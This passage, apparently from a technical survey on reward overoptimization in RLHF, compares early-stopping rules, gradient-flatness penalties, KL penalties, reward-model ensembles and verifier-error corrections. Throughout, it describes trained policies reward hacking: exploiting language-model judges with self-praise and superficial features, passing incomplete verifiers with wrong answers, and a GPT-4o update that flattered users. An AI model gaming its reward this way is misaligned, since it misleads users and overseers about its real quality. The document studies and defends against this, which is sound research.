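Early stopping can at best select the best policy reached during a training run, and Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-Guard* that it may leave the policy undertrained. They changed how training clips large updates to an image generator, which kept the gold score stable at a proxy score comparable to one where Flow-GRPO's gold score had fallen. Ackermann and colleagues also got a much higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward by resetting the reference policy during training.

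### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how much the proxy and true rewards differ, with no measurements of the true reward during training. They studied environments with a finite number of states and actions and described each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is the dot product of these frequencies and the rewards, so it is linear in the frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies without randomness.

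The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move straight in its direction until you reach a face of the polytope, then continue along that face. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises during the first stretch. After a turn, the path may point more than 90° away from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls. The gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next.

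Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the direction of travel makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward can't fall while this sum is 90° or less, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where R₁ is the proxy reward vector, without any part that no change of policy can affect. With θ = 30°, training continues while the proxy rises at least half as fast as it would in an unobstructed direction. If a face turns the path by 70°, the proxy rises only 34% as fast, so training stops. A true reward 30° from the proxy on the other side would be 100° from the new direction and would fall. With θ = 10°, training could safely continue.

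If the gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing, as it does in steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst case of any policy on the path. The worst case is the lowest result across all true rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also gave up a lot of true reward, with average losses ranging from 10% in random environments to 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. In most tests there was no fall to prevent, so stopping could only lose reward. Even among tests with a fall, a fitted line suggests that stopping lost reward on average unless the fall was at least about a fifth of the difference in true reward between the worst and best policies, although individual results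 varied widely.

The rule is hard to use with a learned reward because θ weights all actions equally, including those far from the data. In the one-dimensional example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.94 under the reference policy, an angle of 19°. With equal weight on every x from −10 to 10, the correlation is 0.36, an angle of 69°. A developer who estimated θ from the reward model's data would use 19°, and the guarantee wouldn't hold. With the correct angle, training would have to stop once the proxy rose at less than 93% of its unobstructed rate, which would allow almost no turning. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. They acknowledge that if the estimate is too small, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

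### Choosing when to stop in practice

Developers who can't measure the true reward need a substitute that doesn't share the proxy's errors. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a method that Anthropic used in 2022. Its researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of the models. A widening gap between the two models' scores indicates that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was optimized against. The method can't reveal errors that both models learned from the same labelers.

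Another substitute is a benchmark or other evaluation that training doesn't optimize. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then declined. In the others, it rose until the end.

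| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| 65% of planned training completed | 100% | 64.5% |

These results show the value of a good evaluation more than they validate the rule, because the simulated score differs from true quality only by random noise. The savings also depend on how often the model is evaluated. Zhang and colleagues evaluated after every 15% of training by default, but with evaluations only every 30%, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computing time.

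Real evaluations can miss the decline. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge plus a bonus for a superficial feature of the response. They recorded the score without the bonus so they could tell when the policy began to exploit the bonus. On the same instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, at step 301 for a format and at step 478 for self-praise, so no fixed number of steps would suit all three.

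The model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge, it scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training. A developer who watched only Arena-Hard would have seen no reason to stop training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same features the model had learned to exploit.

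OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to Lambert, the reward included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model approved of nearly anything users said. Offline benchmark results were good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers felt something was off, but no evaluation measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and withdrew it three days later.

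An evaluation is more useful when it tests something the reward doesn't directly encourage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reward hacking with a helpfulness reward model coincided with worse performance on complex reasoning. Developers can also choose among saved checkpoints after training. Lambert notes that the developers of the open language model Olmo 3 released a checkpoint that did better on mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of those that scored highest on chat benchmarks judged by language models.

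Developers can also decide when to stop by monitoring how unusual the responses are, without measuring their quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tracks the share of responses that are outliers in the space its specialized reward model learns, for example those so far out that fewer than 1% of reference responses would be expected to lie as far. Training stops when this share rises. In tests with Llama 2 7B on two datasets, this method gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty. The policy can train on an ordinary reward model, but the developer still needs the specialized one to detect outliers.

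Earlier runs are a poor guide to when exploitation will begin. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Onset varied widely even between repeats of the same recipe, and a model that exploited loopholes more often at the start could take longer to reach onset.

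They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, tracking how often the model solved each problem, exploited the loophole or did neither. For eight new recipes with a four-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of the same recipe. The method requires detecting cheating, which is easier with known loopholes in code than with a learned reward. At onset as defined here, half the answers already exploit the loophole, so a developer using the prediction to decide when to stop would need a much lower threshold.

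## Seeking flat regions of the reward

KL penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy moves, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable with distance. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's weights. They argue that errors in a reward model are often narrow peaks, so a policy that avoids steep regions should avoid many of these errors.

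### The penalty and its update

Ideally, Ackermann and colleagues would maximize the proxy reward minus the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own responses. Computing that loss would take fresh labels throughout training, so they replace it with the squared length of the policy's gradient. Write θ for the policy's weights and J(θ) for its average proxy reward. The objective is then

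J(θ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike an input-gradient penalty on a reward model, this is an optimizer-side limit.

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. The method approximates them with two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute g₁ = ∇J(θ) from a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, to θ − εg₁, and compute the gradient g₂ there from the same responses.
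3. Return to θ and take a step in the direction g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

Computing the second gradient adds little time to each step. In one experiment on mathematics problems, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. Both γ and ε were 0.001 in the mathematics experiments, so the update direction was g₂, apart from clipping. Using g₂ is close to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an established way to find flat minima, which also uses the gradient at a nearby, worse point.

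For a policy with a single weight, the direction of the update is about J′(1 − γJ″), where J′ is the slope of J and J″ is the rate at which the slope changes. At a maximum J′ is zero, so the penalty is zero too, and even a very sharp peak keeps its height and location. The penalty affects only whether training reaches a maximum. Where the reward is getting steeper, J″ is positive and the climb slows, and where J″ exceeds 1/γ the update reverses direction.

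### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument begins with the fact that the change in J between two nearby settings of the weights is at most their distance times the largest gradient between them. Training that keeps gradients small therefore favors flat maxima, where moving the weights a short distance lowers the average reward by at most a small amount ℓ.

The second step goes from weights to responses. It assumes that a response is a list of continuous numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, and that the network sets only the mean. Let D be the distance that the mean can move when the weights move a short way, let Z be the random part of the response, and suppose that the proxy's slope changes by at most S per unit of distance. At a flat maximum, the slope at the mean response is then at most

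G = ℓ/D + SD/2 + S·E‖Z‖.

Two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in score by more than K only if at least one of them is further from the mean than r = (K/δ − G)/S. The probability of this is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). For example, suppose the response is one number with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let S = 2 and D = 1. Then at most 5.6% of close pairs differ in score by more than 5 points per unit of distance when ℓ = 1, and at most 0.4% do when ℓ = 0.1.

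The last step assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. Responses within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so a proxy that separates them by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ, must be wrong about them. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are like this, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

2 ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² P.

With Lδ = 1 and K = 3, this is about 0.1P.

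These steps don't guarantee that the reward is accurate. The second step gives an upper limit on P, but the third gives only a lower limit on the loss. A flat maximum therefore rules out one source of error, but the loss can still be large when P is zero.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, a language model doesn't draw it from a normal distribution, and the result depends on how one measures distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the distance between hidden states, so that responses with similar meanings count as close. They acknowledge that in mathematics, arguably only a single answer in a specific format deserves any reward, in which case the true reward has no useful Lipschitz constant.

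Language models can also have small gradients for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one of which scores 27 points more, and a single weight sets the log-odds between them. If the policy gives the higher-scoring response with probability p, the gradient is 27p(1 − p), which is 6.75 at p = 0.5 but 0.027 at p = 0.999. A policy that has settled on an exploit therefore has a small gradient, whatever the true quality of the response.

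### An isolated peak and a steady slope

The same formula applies to the 3,000-word response, which leads by 27 points and starts with a probability of one in a million. Here J″ is 27p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which peaks at 2.6 when p = 21%. At γ = 1, the penalty stops the climb in probability when J″ reaches 1, at p = 4.2%. The ornate response from the earlier example leads by only 2 points, so its J″ never exceeds 0.19 and the penalty doesn't stop its climb. The gradient penalty can therefore block a jump to an isolated response with a huge score while allowing ordinary improvements.

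Shrinking the scores weakens this protection. If weight decay cuts all the scores to a third, the long response leads by 9 points, J″ peaks at 0.87, and the policy moves entirely to the long response at γ = 1. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the same cut kept the policy on short responses.

The penalty is less effective against a constant slope. In the one-dimensional example, the policy is normal with a fixed variance, the proxy is the line 2x − 0.25, and the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of 22 on the range from −10 to 10. All the assumptions about the policy and the rewards hold. If the policy's only weight is its mean μ, then J = 2μ − 0.25 and the gradient is 2 everywhere. The penalty is therefore the same for every policy and has no effect, so the mean moves to the edge of the range.

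The theorem does not reveal the error either, because the proxy's slope of 2 is far below 22 and no pair counts as too sharp. Yet the proxy is badly wrong, since it scores x = 5.25 one point above x = 4.75 when the true reward at x = 5.25 is 4 points lower. On this pair, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is 1.2 higher for the proxy than for the true reward.

The outcome also depends on how the network represents the policy. If the mean is the product of two weights, μ = uv, the squared gradient is 4(u² + v²) and the penalty becomes weight decay on the policy. The mean then returns to 0 when γ is above 0.5 and still moves to the edge when γ is below 0.5, even though the proxy and the available policies haven't changed. The known drawbacks of SAM listed in *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) include sensitivity to the scale of the weights and not always reaching flat minima. *Robust Policy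 Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids the dependence on the representation by seeking a reward that is flat across all policies within a certain KL divergence.

### Moving the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first tested their idea on reference resets, an existing technique that keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, here every 200 steps. They used the Reddit summarization task with an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the dataset's, for two open language model families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

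| Model | Before training | DPO | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, repeated resets change the best policy in the same way as lowering β. However, none of the fixed β values that the researchers tried for Pythia 1B matched the resets, which suggests that resets have some further effect. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k in round k worked better than a constant β, but not as well as the resets.

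The researchers' explanation is that long rounds lead to flatter regions. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the sharpness (measured as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the weights) and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. However, the researchers attribute the weaker results of the β schedule to the fact that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region found in the previous round. This is an effect of anchoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

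Staying near the original reference policy and staying where the reward is accurate are therefore different goals. More direct support comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a strong gradient penalty. The reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its initial value, even though the starting model had produced the responses in the reward model's training data. The researchers didn't see this with a KL penalty or resets. However, the loss can also fall because the pairs become easier to tell apart. It also only compares the policy's responses with each other, so a reward model that overrated all of them equally would still have a low loss.

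### Replacing the KL penalty

The main test of the explicit penalty used Qwen 2.5 models and AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset. GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the policies' responses against reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
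| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, but its clear lead at three billion parameters comes from a single set of runs, in which Ackermann and colleagues tried only two values of β. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole procedure three times, including reward model training. The average win rates were 32.6% with the gradient penalty, 30.6% with resets and 30.4% with a KL penalty. These differences are small compared with the spread between repetitions, which was 28.3% to 40.2% for the gradient penalty. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did better than the gradient penalty (42.4% versus 40.2%), which fits the idea that the penalty helps most when the reward is poor.

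The results for the explicit penalty are less favorable on summarization. In tests of implementation choices with Pythia 1B, its best result was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. The researchers don't present these runs as a comparison, and the training lengths may have differed.

The largest gains came when the judge was a language model. The policies solved school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared each solution with the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems and, for comparison, the results when an exact check of the answer replaced the judge.

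| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the smaller policy learned to exploit the judge through superficial features of its answers. The judge's scores kept rising after the true accuracy had peaked, and the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. This looks like the sharp error that the theory describes, since changes unrelated to mathematics gave a wrong answer a high score. The researchers reused β and γ from other experiments without tuning them for these problems, so a better β might narrow the gap.

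### Other reasons why flatness might help

The gradient penalty also improved accuracy when an exact check determined whether the answer was right. On MATH, a harder dataset, it raised the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues regard the focus on easy problems as a form of reward hacking. But the check doesn't reward wrong answers, so the penalty must have improved accuracy in some way other than steering the model away from wrong answers that earn reward.

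Kim and colleagues, who combine SAM with GRPO, argue instead that SAM keeps the policy from concentrating on the correct solutions it already favors. In their experiments, adding SAM raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct, without lowering the accuracy of single attempts. Their argument doesn't involve errors in the reward. It treats any response that passes the automatic check as correct, so it would apply equally to rare good solutions and rare exploits.

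Image generation is a better test of the original theory, because images are continuous and have a natural measure of distance. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) measured the proxy reward's sharpness, which is how far it drops when an image changes slightly in the worst direction. As they trained an image generator, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one independent reward model's scores and −0.67 with another's. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because sharpness and the scores may simply have drifted as training went on.

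They then trained on the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of each image, and applied the same idea to the generator's weights. With one training method, this raised the proxy from 24.9 to 32.0 and an independent score from 0.03 to 0.53. Because the proxy also rose, the method seems to have improved optimization in general, not just restrained it. Most of the evaluation used other reward models, supplemented by 17 human raters. Training on the worst-case reward would not help if the reward were a straight line. In the one-dimensional example, the worst-case reward is 2x − 0.25 − 2ρ, so every score falls by 2ρ and the maximum stays at the edge.

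### Wrong responses with the same score as right ones

Ackermann and colleagues say their theory doesn't rule out maxima that are flat but wrong. If a proxy has them, the penalty could even cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with such maxima.

Seeking flat regions may not prevent errors when the reward comes from an incomplete automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a check, or verifier, that gives a reward of 1 to every correct response and to some incorrect ones, such as programs that pass the available tests but fail on other inputs. Accepted errors score the same as correct responses, so there is no peak for a flatness penalty to avoid. If the verifier accepts everything, the average reward is always 1, so its gradient and the penalty are both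 zero, however many responses are wrong.

Their main negative result is that no method that uses only the prompts, responses, rewards and policy can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B, but only A is correct. If only B were correct instead, the rewards would be the same, so the method would make the same updates. Those updates would have to make B rarer without making A rarer in the first case and do the reverse in the second, which is impossible.

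This applies to both KL and gradient penalties, since neither depends on which accepted responses are correct. Unlike a gradient penalty, though, a KL penalty limits how much the share of accepted errors can change. At a divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy, for instance, that share can have changed by at most 10 percentage points.

Moya and colleagues illustrated the result in a small simulation with known correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They tried several penalty strengths and evaluated each run twice, the second time with the labels of correct responses and accepted errors exchanged. With no penalty or a weak one, some or all of the updates reduced errors without losing correct responses under the exchanged labels, but none did under the original ones. With the strongest penalty, fewer than a quarter of the updates did so under the original labels,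 and none did under the exchanged ones. In a separate neural network simulation, accepted errors became more common despite the gradient penalty.

Moya and colleagues point out that the result doesn't contradict the theory of flat maxima, because that theory assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. This assumption provides information about correctness, so it can rule out some ways of exchanging the labels. It can't help when correct and incorrect responses are far apart and score the same.

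Labels for some of the accepted responses supply the missing information. In one test, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers labelled a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the labels to correct each update, 95.2% of responses were correct.

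## Combining, exchanging and removing the limits

Moya and colleagues corrected the reward signal itself by labelling some of the responses that a verifier accepted. KL and gradient penalties leave the reward unchanged and affect only which policies training reaches. Researchers disagree about which approach to rely on more.

### The case for each side

The case for limiting the optimizer has four premises:

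1. A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to its training data.
2. Regularizing the reward model doesn't settle the scores of all other responses. There are so many of them that a poor one probably still scores highest.
3. An optimizer without a limit of its own heads for the highest score. Zhao describes the result as a collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.
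4. A limit on the distance from the reference policy works even if nobody knows where the errors are.

On this view, only a limit on the optimizer controls where it ends up.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for repairing the reward instead:

1. For a suitable β, maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty is the same as maximizing that reward over all policies within some fixed KL divergence of the reference.
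2. Inside this region, the optimizer still seeks the highest proxy reward, errors included.
3. The region leaves out good policies as well as bad ones, and a large divergence isn't harmful in itself.

They conclude that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it, and call it a "last-resort hedge".

Limiting the policy's distance from a reference policy helps only if the reference is close to the reward model's data. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can also gain a great deal of proxy reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. Repairing the reward requires information about where it is wrong, which the existing comparisons may not contain. The two approaches also overlap in practice. In the PPO experiments by Fu and colleagues, lowering a ceiling on the reward had much the same effect as raising the KL coefficient.

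### Planning for errors in the reward

Wang and colleagues assume that the true scores of the responses to a prompt differ from the proxy scores by at most δ in total. Ordinary robust optimization would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the policy's most probable response, so the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − δ max π(y).

Their own method minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the difference between the policy's true reward and that of the best policy for the same true scores. Up to a constant, this means maximizing

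Σ π(y) r(y) − max [ r(y) − δ π(y) ].

Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Planning for the worst-case reward gives the top two responses a probability of 50% each. Planning for the worst-case regret gives them 75% and 25%, so it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if this ranking is correct, the regret-based policy never has a lower true reward than the policy based on worst-case reward.

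At an extrapolated maximum, however, the ranking is wrong. The exact regret-based solution hedges between responses but does not move the maximum, so the response with the highest proxy score always gets the largest share. If the only choices are an ordinary response and the 3,000-word response that leads by 27 points, the policy always gives the long response when δ is below 27. At δ = 54 it does so three quarters of the time, and no value of δ brings the share below half. As δ grows, the policy approaches equal probabilities for all possible responses, which for text would mean mostly gibberish.

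In training, the algorithm samples a group of responses and adds a bonus to those that score well but are improbable compared with the rest of the group. It has no KL penalty, but δ increases with the policy's KL divergence from the reference because Wang and colleagues expect the reward model's errors to grow as the policy moves away. The case for limiting the optimizer relies on the same premise.

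The test used a Qwen 2.5 policy with half a billion parameters and a larger reward model for the gold reward. The table shows the best gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs and measured relative to the starting policy.

| Method | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Mean of several reward models | 0.94 | 33.3 |
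| Mean minus a deduction for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Support constraint | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Information-theoretic reward model | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The regret-based method did best, and planning for the worst-case reward did worst. But none of the runs had a KL penalty, so the benchmark doesn't compare repairing the reward with limiting the optimizer. Each result is the peak of a run, which a developer could find only by measuring the gold reward and stopping when it peaked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far from the initial one, and some of their guarantees cover only policies within a fixed distance of it.

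### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) varied both sides in an earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had seven billion. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

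With best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance deduction led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses to choose from, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, the minimum and the variance deduction reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required β = 0.2, and performance fell considerably.

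Best-of-n and PPO probably differ because best-of-n has a built-in limit on how far the policy can move from the reference. Choosing among 12,500 responses keeps the policy within about 8.4 nats, whereas PPO can keep moving it for as long as the score rises.

The one-dimensional example shows why an ensemble may need such a limit. Suppose three reward models are straight lines with slopes of 1.8, 2 and 2.2 that meet at x = 0. To the right of zero, their minimum is the line with slope 1.8, so its maximum is still at x = 10, the edge of the range. The variance of the three scores is about 0.027x², so deducting λ times the variance from their mean puts the peak at x = 37.5/λ. The maximum therefore stays at the edge unless λ exceeds 3.75, and moving it to the true maximum at x = 1 takes λ = 37.5. The scores differ only slightly because all three models share the same error of continuing in a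 straight line past the true maximum.

Ensembles are unlikely to have helped mainly by shrinking the scores, which would make the same β more effective. The scores would have to shrink twentyfold for β = 0.01 to have the same effect as β = 0.2, and taking the minimum of five similar scores probably doesn't shrink them that much. Instead, the variance deduction apparently kept the policy among responses on which the five models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20% with the deduction.

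In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ensembles peaked lower than plain PPO. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result by Coste and colleagues, who compared policies at the end of training, because an ensemble can reduce the decline after the peak without raising the peak itself.

### Updating the reward model during training

Another combination keeps the KL penalty and adapts the reward model as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's hidden states into the last stage of the reward model and retrain only that stage after each policy update. Compared with RLOO and a fixed reward model, this raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on summarization.

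The method needs no new labels because, for each prompt, it treats the response with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the update reinforces the error. The reward model therefore adapts to the policy's responses without gaining new information about quality, and the method still needs another limit to keep the policy away from exploits.

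### Adding a norm limit to a KL penalty

Two limits on the optimizer can also complement each other. *NormGuard* studies image generators that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity vector that determines how the picture changes. Training on a reward made these vectors 5% to 15% longer than the original model's and gave the pictures too much contrast and overly sharp edges.

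The usual KL penalty for such generators is proportional to ‖v − v₀‖², where v₀ is the original model's velocity. The researchers added a penalty on length alone:

λ max( 0, (‖v‖² − ‖v₀‖²) / ‖v₀‖² ).

Suppose v₀ has length 1. Making it 10% longer and turning it by 6° both move it by about 0.1, so their KL penalties are about the same. The norm penalty is 0.21λ for the longer velocity and zero for the turned one.

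The table shows results without and with the norm penalty at three KL strengths. A separate network judged how realistic the pictures looked.

| KL coefficient | Proxy reward | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.898 → 0.910 | 0.259 → 0.274 |
| 0.0001 | 0.900 → 0.911 | 0.270 → 0.278 |
| 0.001 | 0.903 → 0.899 | 0.256 → 0.329 |

The norm penalty improved realism at every KL strength, especially the highest, while the KL penalty alone made little difference. The result without either penalty matches a checkpoint from step 160 of a 200-step run. Realism had fallen to 0.240 by step 200, so the norm penalty's gain without a KL penalty may be larger than the table shows.

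These comparisons cover one generator and one reward. They aren't evidence for weight decay or other norm limits in a reward model, because the velocity is the policy's own output. They do indicate that a more specific penalty can prevent a harmful kind of change that a penalty on total distance allows.

### A cautious first stage

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that anchoring a policy more strongly to the reference in a first stage of training made the next stage less safe. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter policy on comparisons at three anchoring strengths (β). They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. They measured damage as the amount by which the proxy reward exceeded true accuracy, summed over the second stage. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and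 145.8 at β = 2.38.

They suggest that strong anchoring makes responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But output variety, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three strengths, and the most strongly anchored policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first. With only three values, an increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

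The damage measure is also unreliable. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their initial values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and ignores negative results. In the most weakly anchored run, the difference fell to about −3 million. The first measured accuracy was probably zero, so dividing by a number close to zero made any later correct answers look like an enormous improvement. The low damage in this run may therefore have little to do with reward hacking.

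The study is weak evidence that caution does harm. A simpler reason not to rely on caution in an earlier stage is that the policy from the first stage became the reference for the second, so any KL penalty in the second stage measured distance from this new starting point.

### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

Developers who train models on mathematics and programming often replace the reward model with a rule. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason at length, avoids reward hacking of a learned reward by giving +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. It also omits the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point and doesn't need the restriction. According to Wang and colleagues, plain PPO with rule-based rewards has also improved reasoning at scale without a KL penalty.

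A KL penalty can become large when responses are long. If training changes a model's reasoning by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total divergence over 10,000 tokens is 500 nats. An objective that sums the divergence over all tokens then subtracts 5 points at β = 0.01, while a correct answer scores only 2 points more than a wrong one.

The KL penalty also resists improvement. *Rate or Fate?* analyses a KL penalty on the total probability of wrong answers and finds that it pulls the log-odds of a wrong answer back towards their value under the reference policy. If the reference policy is wrong 40% of the time, the penalty opposes a fall in the error rate to 10% as well as a rise to 70%.

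When an exact rule computes the reward, every response with the highest reward is correct, so there is no extrapolated maximum to guard against. This removes the main argument for limiting the optimizer.

Some developers keep the penalty even with rule-based rewards. Lambert notes its use in this setting, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as part of DeepSeek's training recipe for its reasoning model R1. That recipe also omits reward models that score individual reasoning steps, partly because a policy can exploit them.

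One reason to keep the penalty is to preserve abilities that the rule doesn't test. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it for models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and for most of training scored higher on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. Its performance then declined, while the penalized model's kept improving. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks throughout, and its training was more stable.

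Many rules are inexact and accept some wrong responses, and Moya and colleagues show that these errors can reinforce themselves. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a growing share tends to grow further unless learning to avoid rejected responses counteracts it. They also prove that the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training are not enough to determine whether any accepted response is wrong.

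A learned reward can be worse than an incomplete rule because it can score an error above every correct response. Reasoning training with rule-based rewards has succeeded without a KL penalty, but this is a poor argument for removing the penalty when the reward is learned.

### How far a policy moves and what it finds

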